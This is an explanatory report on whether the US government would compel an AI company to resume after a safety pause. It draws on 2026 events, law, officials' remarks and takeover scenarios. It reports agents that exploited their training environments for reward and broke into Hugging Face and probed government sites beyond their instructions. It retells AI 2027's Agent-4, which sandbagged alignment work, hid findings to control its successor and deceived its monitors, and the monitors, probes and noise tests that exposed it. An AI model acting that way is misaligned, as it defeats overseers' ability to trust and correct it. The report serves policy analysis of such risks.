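# Whether Governments Would Force an AI Company to Resume After a Safety Pause

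## What would it mean to force an AI company to resume?

A safety pause is a company's decision to stop training, using or releasing an advanced AI model because it has evidence that the model may be dangerous. A government may not welcome a pause, since the model can matter to its armed forces, its economy and its position against rivals. Suppose a leading American developer finds signs that its newest model is deceiving the people who built it. The company stops using the model and tells officials in Washington why. The government could order the company to resume, take it over, turn to a competitor, leave it alone, or support the pause. As of December 2026, nobody had reported a government ordering a paused AI company to resume, so a forecast has to rely on related cases, the law and what officials have said.

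The model in this example is a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment. Its deceit would be a form of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Training can produce misalignment unintentionally. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever scored well, including a forbidden shortcut. OpenAI found evidence of this after its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In one training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some earned rewards after doing so.

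Deception is a worse finding than a shortcut, because a company that suspects deception can no longer trust a model's good behavior in tests. According to analysts for the California State Assembly, the "critical safety incidents" covered by the state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, unless the deceit occurs in a test built to provoke it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the developer must then report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The call to Washington in the example is separate from this state reporting duty.

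### Training, internal use and release

A company can pause training, which is the computation that produces a model or makes it more capable. It can pause internal use, such as staff having the model write code or run experiments. Or it can pause only the release to customers.

Anthropic chose the last of these in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company limited the release of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, out of concern that criminals would use it to attack critical infrastructure. Limiting a model's release still leaves it running inside the company. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), warned that insiders could misuse an unreleased model and that it could leak to adversaries. She would rather have someone assess each company's most capable models every quarter or so than rely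 on a check just before launch, when the commercial pressure to hurry is strongest.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company paused in the summer. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, though smaller runs went ahead to test the safeguards. Much of the work on Astra, its forthcoming model, was also still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

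The second pause came in September, after OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The company warned the agencies involved and paused training of its latest models, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after 11 days, but by Condon's dating the pause lasted less than a week. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had tightened security and cut frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

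These two episodes are the closest real events to the opening example, but the government had very little to override in them. OpenAI continued part of its work and said throughout that it meant to resume. The problem was agents that broke into systems or overstepped their instructions, which is quite different from a model that hides its aims from its developers. An open-ended stop on a model that the Pentagon or the White House badly wanted would test officials' patience much more.

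### Five responses

Each of the five responses needs an outward sign, or nobody could tell afterwards which one had occurred.

| Response | Act that would mark it |
|---|---|
| Compel resumption | An order, or a threat the company gives in to, that restarts the work it had stopped |
| Take the company over | The government acquires ownership, or its officials gain the power to direct the research |
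| Substitute a competitor | A contract that moves the paused company's government work to a rival |
| Leave the company alone | Officials know of the pause, and no order, penalty or replacement contract follows |
| Support or extend the pause | Public backing, help with testing, or an order that keeps the model off the market or stops other developers too |

Threats belong in the first row because a company may yield before anyone signs an order. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, argues that a request is voluntary "in name only" when the government has just punished another company for refusing. Compelled resumption is therefore hard to observe, because from outside, a company that restarts after a threat looks much like one that has fixed the problem it paused for.

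A government takeover is usually called nationalization, though The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cautions that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies. Strictly, it means government ownership or direct control, but some writers use "soft nationalization" for official control that grows step by step without ownership. For a paused company, the practical test is who decides whether the training run restarts. A takeover would not necessarily end the pause, since officials who saw the test results themselves might decide to keep the model switched off.

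There is a near precedent for replacing a paused company with a competitor. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic in a contract dispute. Officials who can switch suppliers don't need to fight the company that paused. Whether the pause still protects anyone then depends on whether the competitor's model has the same fault, which it may if it was trained in much the same way.

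Senior officials have described something close to the fourth response as their policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on Fox News in September 2026 that a company that believes it is building something unsafe can simply stop and needs nobody to force it, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). In the same month, Trump adviser David Sacks said developers were responsible for safety and called the wider alarm "becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Both men were answering calls for regulation, not dealing with a company that had just withdrawn a model the government relied on, so it would be rash to read their remarks as a promise for that case.

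The closest government action to the fifth response came in June 2026, when the administration asked OpenAI, on security grounds, to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and to have access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The government wanted more caution than the company had planned, which is the reverse of the conflict in the opening example.

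*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) divides the possibilities differently, into four paths for the world as a whole: an internationally coordinated halt, a US national project that races for dominance, light-touch regulation, and a standoff in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. The first three correspond roughly to extending a pause, taking companies over, and leaving them alone. The paper has no separate path for compelled resumption, probably because it classifies national strategies, while an order to resume is a dispute between one government and one company.

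### Resumption and access

Most of the real evidence about coercion concerns compelled access, in which an order or threat makes a company hand over an existing model on terms it has refused, rather than resumption. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize defense orders, because it wanted Anthropic to change its terms of service. It ended by designating the company a supply chain risk, as jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Anthropic had not paused anything. It had a finished model and refused to supply it on the Pentagon's terms.

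Forcing a company to supply a finished model is different from forcing it to restart research. A finished model is a set of files and a service that runs them, and a customer can check fairly quickly whether it works. Restarting research requires skilled people to design experiments, interpret odd results and decide what to try next, on a system some of them believe to be dangerous. They can resign or work slowly, and an official would struggle to tell reluctance from caution. So the Anthropic dispute is decent evidence that this administration will threaten an AI company to get what it wants, but much weaker evidence that a threat could get a halted project moving.

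Compelled access and compelled resumption overlap in one case. If a company withdrew a finished model from its government customers after finding signs of deception, and the Pentagon forced it to restore the service, the Pentagon would be compelling both. The opening example could easily go this way, with officials accepting the halt to the training run but still insisting on having the suspect model.

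### One company's pause and a pause by all

In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was talking about the country, while Kratsios's advice to simply stop was about a single firm with doubts about its own product. The two positions are compatible, because an administration can refuse to slow the industry without objecting when one company stops.

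The people who build the models mostly ask for a collective pause. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic had written in a June essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The Internet Governance Project (2026) dismissed the essay as a more rational-sounding version of doom predictions that had not come true.

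Anthropic argues that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees that a single lab's pause would accomplish little. That seems right if the purpose is to give the world more time. But the company in the opening example only wants to avoid running a model it no longer trusts, which it can do by itself.

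Antitrust law also treats a company pausing alone differently from companies pausing together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade, and a company that stops on its own has made no such agreement. Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers learn of the failure and pause similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting set safety thresholds. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself, but grows if each lab contracts with a shared auditor who triggers the pauses. If the labs sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it as a plain restriction of output without hearing the safety argument. A plaintiff would also use the commitments and inspections that enforce a joint pause to prove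 that the agreement existed.

While one company is stopped, officials who want progress can buy from another. If every American developer stopped together, there would be no domestic alternative, and a government determined to continue would have to force a developer to resume, take one over, or challenge the agreement in court.

### Who would decide in Washington

The phrase "the government" covers several bodies with different powers, and they need not want the same thing.

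- The president directs the executive agencies, largely through executive orders, and holds the powers of the Defense Production Act. Trump also announced an "AI Force" in September 2026 to coordinate the response when AI systems go out of control, 凤凰网科技 reported.
- The Pentagon buys AI for military use. It can move contracts between suppliers, and it can designate a company a supply chain risk, a finding that the company endangers national security, which can bar it from defense work.
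- The Commerce Department runs export controls, the rules that require a license before a company supplies a technology to foreign countries or persons. The administration used them against Anthropic in 2026, a step the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented.
- The intelligence agencies estimate how close foreign rivals are. They may come to judge American models too: a White House framework of March 2026 would have national security agencies build their own expertise in evaluating frontier AI, in place of a regulator able to block or nationalize companies, according to a summary by TBPN Digest (2026).
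- Congress could require developers to stop at set danger thresholds, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term, or it could give the executive new powers to compel them. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found it in no hurry to do anything.
- The courts would rule on whether an order was lawful if the company contested it, and could suspend the order in the meantime.

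### The evidence available

No known case matches the opening example in full. OpenAI stopped work and warned federal agencies, but no official is known to have pressed it to restart. The Pentagon coerced Anthropic, but over a model already in service. The remaining evidence is less direct. AI takeover scenarios depict the decision itself, sometimes in detail, but their outcomes are invented. Statutes and court rulings limit what a president may order but don't establish whether he would want to. Officials' public statements give some indication of their intentions, mostly in general terms and often with China in mind. Other evidence comes from cases in which Washington itself restricted a model, older cases in which scientists or companies tried to withdraw from work their governments valued, and the conduct of China, Britain and the European Union, whose governments have different powers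 over the companies on their soil.

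## How do AI takeover scenarios portray the government's response to a pause?

An AI takeover scenario is a story, usually dated month by month, about how AI systems could end up beyond human control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of officials facing a possible pause. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it that April. In the story, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs of misalignment in its best model while DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival, is two months behind. Government officials help decide whether OpenBrain stops using the model. They never order the company to resume, because it never stops on its own.

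### The evidence against Agent-4

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain rewarded the model for succeeding at difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 has learned to appear honest. It intends to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of following the company's rules.

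An older model, Agent-3, tests and monitors Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research tasks. Since noise should make a model worse, the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. OpenBrain also uses probes, which are trained to detect certain kinds of thinking from a model's internal activity. They show Agent-4 dwelling on deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

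The safety team's third piece of evidence comes from models it deliberately misaligned in order to study them. These experiments indicate that a model hostile to the company would stay hostile through OpenBrain's training, and that nobody would be able to tell. They don't establish that Agent-4 is such a model, and the probes also raise false alarms. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that there is "no smoking gun."

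In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve the company's newest AI, Agent-4, and bring back its predecessor, Agent-3, to design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but hesitate, because the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and a pause could hand the lead to China. Officials hear from worried researchers on one side and less worried researchers and executives on the other. Since OpenBrain is divided and has not already paused, a vote to continue doesn't mean overruling the company.

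### The leak and the Oversight Committee

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Until then, officials had relied largely on OpenBrain's word, including its assurance to the president in August that its systems had been extensively tested and were fully obedient. Security rules had also reduced the number of employees likely to warn him. OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon required clearances for anyone working on its models, and the company had sidelined or fired employees sympathetic to AI safety because it feared they would talk.

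The leak sets off a public backlash. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House worries about misalignment, lost jobs and how powerful a single private company has become. It expands the existing Pentagon contract to create an Oversight Committee, in which several government employees and OpenBrain's leaders jointly manage the company. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea after employees protest.

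The concerned researchers ask this committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

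Ten people vote in the story, but it doesn't specify how many of them are officials or how any member votes, so a reader can't tell whether the government could outvote the company. A forecast would badly need these details, because the company could outvote three officials, while a committee with seven would be close to a government takeover.

### Two votes of six to four

The story splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, which produces whatever evidence will persuade the committee to trust it. China, frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them, and in 2030 the AI systems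 kill almost everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way because of public pressure and its members' own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies had been using to coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate earlier versions of the model and question each one about its past work. The versions' accounts contradict one another, and the researchers conclude that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries about how AI systems work internally so it could use them to control its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 is much less useful, speeding up AI research 20-fold compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

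In both endings, officials share the decision with OpenBrain's executives and never force a reluctant company back to work. The executives are at least as eager to continue as anyone in the White House. If a human failing is to blame in the story, it is the joint management, which lets each side assume that the other has checked.

Later in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a second request for delay fails. By April 2028 the project has a superintelligent model, Safer-4, which is far more capable than the best humans in every field. Its safety case seems sound, but AI systems wrote most of it, and some members of the alignment team beg for more time. Work continues because DeepCent is close behind. By then the president sits on the Oversight Committee, which oversees the whole project, so this is the nearest thing in the scenario to a government refusing a pause. The refusal occurs in the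 hopeful ending, at a point when there is no leak or proof of deception to add pressure for a pause.

### The companies that the government compels

The Defense Production Act enters the narrative three times, in August, November and December 2027. OpenBrain is the beneficiary each time.

In August the White House draws up a contingency plan. If America's lead is threatened, the government could use the act to take data centers from the companies trailing OpenBrain and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. According to a footnote, this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resisted.

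In the slowdown ending only, the president carries out a version of the plan in November. He uses the act to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The competitors' chief executives have agreed beforehand to accept token payments and not sue, in return for joining a merged project with many of their staff. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a form of soft nationalization. As a result, by December OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, which has caught up with it in capability during the slowdown.

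In its slowdown ending, AI 2027 has the government use the Defense Production Act against OpenBrain's competitors, not OpenBrain itself. OpenBrain has used up its lead by working on safety, and the government restores that lead by transferring the competitors' computers to it. In 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon threatened to use the same law against Anthropic, the company that had refused its demands. The scenario also depends heavily on five rival chief executives giving up their projects within weeks for token payments, which is one of the less believable events in this ending. None of them goes to court, so the scenario doesn't test whether the law permits such an order.

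In *AI 2027*, the government gains control over OpenBrain in steps, most of them before anyone proposes a pause. It gets involved mainly for protection against China, with safety a secondary concern. In February 2027, a staffer writes the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. His advisers from the technology industry tell him that nationalization would ruin a highly productive company, so he only tightens the security terms in OpenBrain's contract. After Chinese agents steal a model, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. Security clearances for employees follow in May. When the question of what to do about Agent-4 comes up in October, the government already has people inside the company and a contract it can amend.

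### Forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made government control his main prediction in "The Project," a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He expected the leading labs and cloud companies to join more or less voluntarily, through defense contracts or a joint venture rather than military seizure, and the core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the shock of rapidly improving models, combined with fear of China, would trigger the project. Officials would be slow to understand what was coming and then act very quickly.

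Aschenbrenner describes no company that stops for safety. Once his government project exists, officials and the people they appoint decide whether to pause. He argues that a healthy lead over China would let the United States use some of that lead to get safety right, so the length of a pause would depend on how far behind China was. Although he doesn't say so himself, his argument suggests that a company that wanted to stop before the project began would probably just make the project start sooner, since officials who already believed that no startup should control such a technology would have a reason to step in.

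*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts where Aschenbrenner's forecast ends, with the government already running AGI development as a single project under its direct control. In this scenario, no private company is left to pause, and safety depends on how the government designs its own project. The paper treats such centralization as the extreme end of a range of possible controls and suggests that the Defense Production Act might supply the authority for it. It also cites a 2024 recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

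Barnett and Scher's four paths are broader than any of these stories, and a paused company's situation would depend heavily on the path taken. Barnett and Scher favor an internationally coordinated halt, in which a company that paused early would simply have stopped before everyone else. On the national project path, officials would decide whether the company resumed work. Under light-touch regulation, the company would be free to stop, but its competitors could continue.

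The fourth path, mutual threats of sabotage, is harder to match with any of the five responses. Officials in Washington might welcome a company's decision to stop as a way out of a crisis, or dislike it as a sign that foreign threats work. Barnett and Scher don't follow an individual company through any of the paths, so these are extrapolations from the strategies they set out.

### A slowdown by agreement

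In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the group's *AI 2040* announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to the Plan A scenario, summarizes its plot in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, after a series of alarming models, the US government concludes that it is losing control of events. Its analysts insist that if America slows down alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous advantage. The president therefore offers China a joint set of rules. China accepts because it has similar fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced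 tie.

The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to survive attempts to cheat. It works roughly like this:

1. Both countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They trace the existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centers. The scenario's estimate is that they find 98.5%.
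3. They move those chips into licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can check what the other is running.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable models may be, and raise it at the same pace in both countries.

The group calculates that a secret project running on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek, keep training models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s both countries pause when their models reach the level of top human experts, and spend the following years using those models to work on alignment.

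Of the five responses to a paused company, this is closest to supporting the pause and extending it to everyone. The government uses compulsion against companies that want to go faster. If one company stopped early because its model seemed deceptive, officials would have much less reason to object, since no competitor at home or in China could legally exceed the ceiling during the pause. However, the scenario assumes that the president acts wisely, which a forecast of official behavior would have to establish. Alexander explains that, under the rules of the exercise, America makes only good decisions while every other country behaves as it normally would.

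Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, reporting a July 2026 interview). He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain's leaders and the committee assume that any slowdown gives the lead to DeepCent. His newer view suggests that a pause by all American developers would lose them less of their lead over China. It gives less support to a company that pauses alone, because Chinese developers could still learn from its American competitors.

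The AI Futures Project has since made narrower proposals. In August 2026 it published tentative ideas for domestic regulation, and on September 30 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. He mentioned to Rodriguez and Cox a measure that would limit how companies divide their computing power, for instance by requiring them to use 80% to serve customers and leaving 20% for research and development. Such a rule would slow research without anyone having to declare a pause.

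### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Response portrayed | Trigger | Assumption about rivals | What officials know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Partial takeover; the committee rejects a pause that staff requested | Leaked memo and public backlash | China is two months behind and would overtake | Disputed evidence, first learned from the press |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Partial takeover, support for a slowdown, compulsion of competitors | The same leak, with fear of misalignment prevailing | China draws level, then falls behind for lack of computing power | The same evidence, then proof of deception |
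| Aschenbrenner | Takeover through contracts or a joint venture | Fast-improving models and fear of China | A large lead would leave room for safety | Little at first, then a sudden awakening |
| Barnett and Scher | Extend the pause, take over, or leave alone, depending on the path; no clear match for sabotage | National strategy, with no single event | Rivals may cooperate, race or threaten sabotage | Varies by path |
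| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Support for a pause, extended to all developers | A run of alarming models | China would race on alone but accepts a deal it can verify | Enough to act wisely, by assumption |

None of the scenarios in the table shows a government forcing a company to resume. One explanation is that these writers mostly expect companies to want to continue, so any effort to slow them comes from worried staff, the public or the state. Another is that once officials share control of a company, they can vote on its decisions and don't need to order it to do anything. A forecaster who takes the scenarios seriously should therefore look for government representatives on joint committees and new clauses in defense contracts, since a public order may never come.

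In *AI 2027*, officials learn about misalignment from a newspaper, and feeling deceived is part of what drives the White House to take seats at OpenBrain. In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI itself warned federal agencies about its agents. A government that hears early and directly from the company has less reason to feel deceived.

### Tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* says that about 25 tabletop exercises informed its scenario. In these exercises, people take roles such as president, chief executive or foreign leader and play through a crisis move by move. The writers credit the exercises with forcing them to be concrete about what each party would do. They also drew on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technical side.

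The scenarios don't report who played the officials in the exercises, what evidence those players saw, or how often they chose to stop. The exercises therefore make the story somewhat more plausible but don't show how likely that choice is. No published exercise is known in which former officials had to decide whether a company that had paused should restart. Such an exercise would be fairly cheap to run, and it would be most informative if the organizers varied the strength of the evidence and the size of the rival's lead between groups and published every result. Even then, players who know the crisis is simulated may be braver, or more reckless, than a president who has to live with the choice.

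### How much weight the stories can bear

Writing a scenario in this much detail tests whether its sequence of events is coherent. Kokotajlo's group calls the method "scenario scrutiny," which Kevin Frazier explained, when he interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, as testing a policy by working through how it would operate in practice. *AI 2027* includes the competitors' data centers because a month-by-month story has to cover what happens to the lead during a pause, which a bare recommendation to pause can leave out.

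Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot needs ten independent events and each has an 80% chance, the whole plot has a chance of about 11%. A scenario can still reasonably include unlikely events, because one without any would be even more unlikely, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But the president's choice in one chapter isn't an estimate of what presidents do.

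Kokotajlo and colleagues based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards, to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point, so the matching 6–4 votes should not be read as even odds. They recommend neither ending. The margin does reflect how fragile they think the decision would be, since one ending would turn into the other if two of the ten members changed sides. They also warn that their forecast is much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards, and the vote takes place in October 2027.

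Kokotajlo's record gives some reason to take his scenarios seriously. In a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. These successes are mostly about technology and spending. The export controls are the only clear success on government policy, and predicting them correctly is weak evidence that he can predict how a president would treat a company that paused over safety fears.

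Much of the argument over *AI 2027* has been about its dates. In November 2025 the writers added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All." The date affects who would be president and how prepared the government would be, but it doesn't settle whether officials would respect a pause.

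One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, objected that the scenario leaves out an obvious possibility, that the US government takes over the AI companies. The reader argued that voters dislike the companies, that candidates compete to offer dramatic solutions, and that a government takeover would outdo all the others. The reader also doubted that politicians would connect AI policy with China in the way the scenario requires. Kokotajlo's remarks to Rodriguez and Cox at least partly answer the objection. He thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control armies of superhuman AI systems. A government takeover would therefore defeat one of the plan's purposes, which explains why the plan doesn't recommend it. The objection still looks strong as a prediction of what an angry public and an ambitious president would do.

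Accelerationists, who want faster AI development, have attacked the plan from the other side and dismiss the fear that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people will enjoy the growth AI brings only if they avoid its dangers. He concedes a good deal about political feasibility. Axios' *First look* at the plan described a gridlocked Congress and an administration that had only just started taking AI safety seriously. He replied that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

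That audience has included Vice President JD Vance, who read *AI 2027* and said in May 2025 that he didn't know whether the United States could pause if China did not. Kokotajlo's group thinks a government-backed slowdown is unlikely, putting the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo adds that even if governments adopted it, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. These are personal judgments, but they are the only explicit odds the group gives for such a slowdown in the interview.

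## When would a rival's progress give a government reason to override a pause?

A government might override a safety pause because a rival country would keep developing AI during it. For the United States, that rival is China. How much ground the United States would lose depends on its current lead, the length of the pause, and how quickly another American company could take over. Officials would also have to weigh the danger of resuming work on a model that its own developer distrusts.

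### The case for overriding

The race argument starts from the claim that a lead in AI is a lead in military and economic power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, so a country with more advanced chips could in effect have a larger workforce than its rivals. AI might also produce a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or locate the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear powers rely on to strike back. Superintelligence would speed up the development of every later weapon as well, and the paper compares a country that had it alone to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

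*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) draws a comparison with air forces, in which a small fleet of fifth-generation aircraft would fare well against a larger second-generation fleet. If this holds for AI, a country that comes second could remain behind permanently, and a pause gives its rival time to reach the next generation first.

Some of the firmest statements of this view come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, so an official who wanted to override an Anthropic pause could quote him in support. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries, as quoted in Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In a Wall Street Journal article he co-wrote, Amodei (2025) predicted that AI would probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history." In November 2026 he was arguing for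 a slower pace, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Supporters of an override can also answer the objection that the model is dangerous. They can argue that the evidence may be a false alarm, as the probes' warnings in *AI 2027* sometimes were. They can also argue that if China would build an equally dangerous model a few months later, with less care, an American pause would only postpone the danger and change who is in charge when it arrives.

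### A misaligned model as a military asset

A country benefits from a lead in AI only if it can control the system that provides the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues, who stress AI's military value, also warn that one state's loss of control would endanger every state. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) raises the same worry about the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks agents as misaligned as the ones involved, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Forcing a company to resume would make its model more capable before anyone had fixed the misalignment.

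In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of them. His first question is fair for a lead of a few months, since armed forces usually take longer than that to put a new system into service. It is weaker if the lead is in AI research itself, where a company can use a better model the day it is ready.

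The other reply is that the national lead doesn't depend on one company alone. If another domestic company can continue its own development, the country keeps most of its lead without anyone resuming work on the suspect model.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a country leads its rival by L months, meaning the rival needs L months to match the country's best current AI model. The country's top company pauses for p months, and its second company is d months behind the first. Everyone who keeps working makes progress at the same speed.

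While the top company stands still, the rival gains on it. After d months the second company draws level with the top company and from then on sets the national pace, so the rival stops gaining. If the pause ends sooner than that, the rival gains only p months. The lead after the pause is therefore

L − min(p, d),

where min(p, d) is the smaller of p and d. Take L = 8, p = 6 and d = 2. The table counts progress in months, starting with the rival at zero.

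| | At the start | Six months later, top company paused | Six months later, all domestic companies paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top company | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second company | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Rival | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Country's lead | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The government has much less to fear from one company's pause than the company does. The pause sets the country back two months, compared with six if every domestic company paused, but it moves the company from two months ahead of its domestic competitor to four months behind. This helps explain why, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, lab employees who want a slowdown say that no lab can risk one alone.

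If the second company is also ahead of the rival (d is less than L), one company's pause can't make the country lose its lead, however long the pause lasts. An override makes the most sense in the opposite case, where the top company is far ahead of its domestic competitors and only just ahead of the rival.

An official could object that the second company's model may have the same fault, in which case that company would have to stop too. If the chance of that is one half, the expected loss from the pause is four months, halfway between two and six. But evidence that the fault is widespread is also a reason to take the first company's warning more seriously.

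### When forcing stops paying

In the example, forcing only the top company to resume saves two months if no other company has paused and six months if they all have. The government has to weigh that time against the chance of serious harm.

Suppose resuming early increases the chance of serious harm by q, and the government would give up H months of lead to avoid that harm. Forcing the company to resume then benefits the government on average only if q is less than the number of months saved divided by H.

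| Harm as bad as losing | Break-even chance, one company paused | Break-even chance, all paused |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (the whole lead) | 25% | 75% |
| 24 months | about 8% | 25% |
| 80 months | 2.5% | 7.5% |

If a government considers the harm ten times worse than losing its whole lead, it should leave a lone company paused when resuming would add more than a 2.5% chance of that harm. The threshold rises if China would soon cause the same harm anyway, because resuming then adds less risk. It falls if the second company's model is safer.

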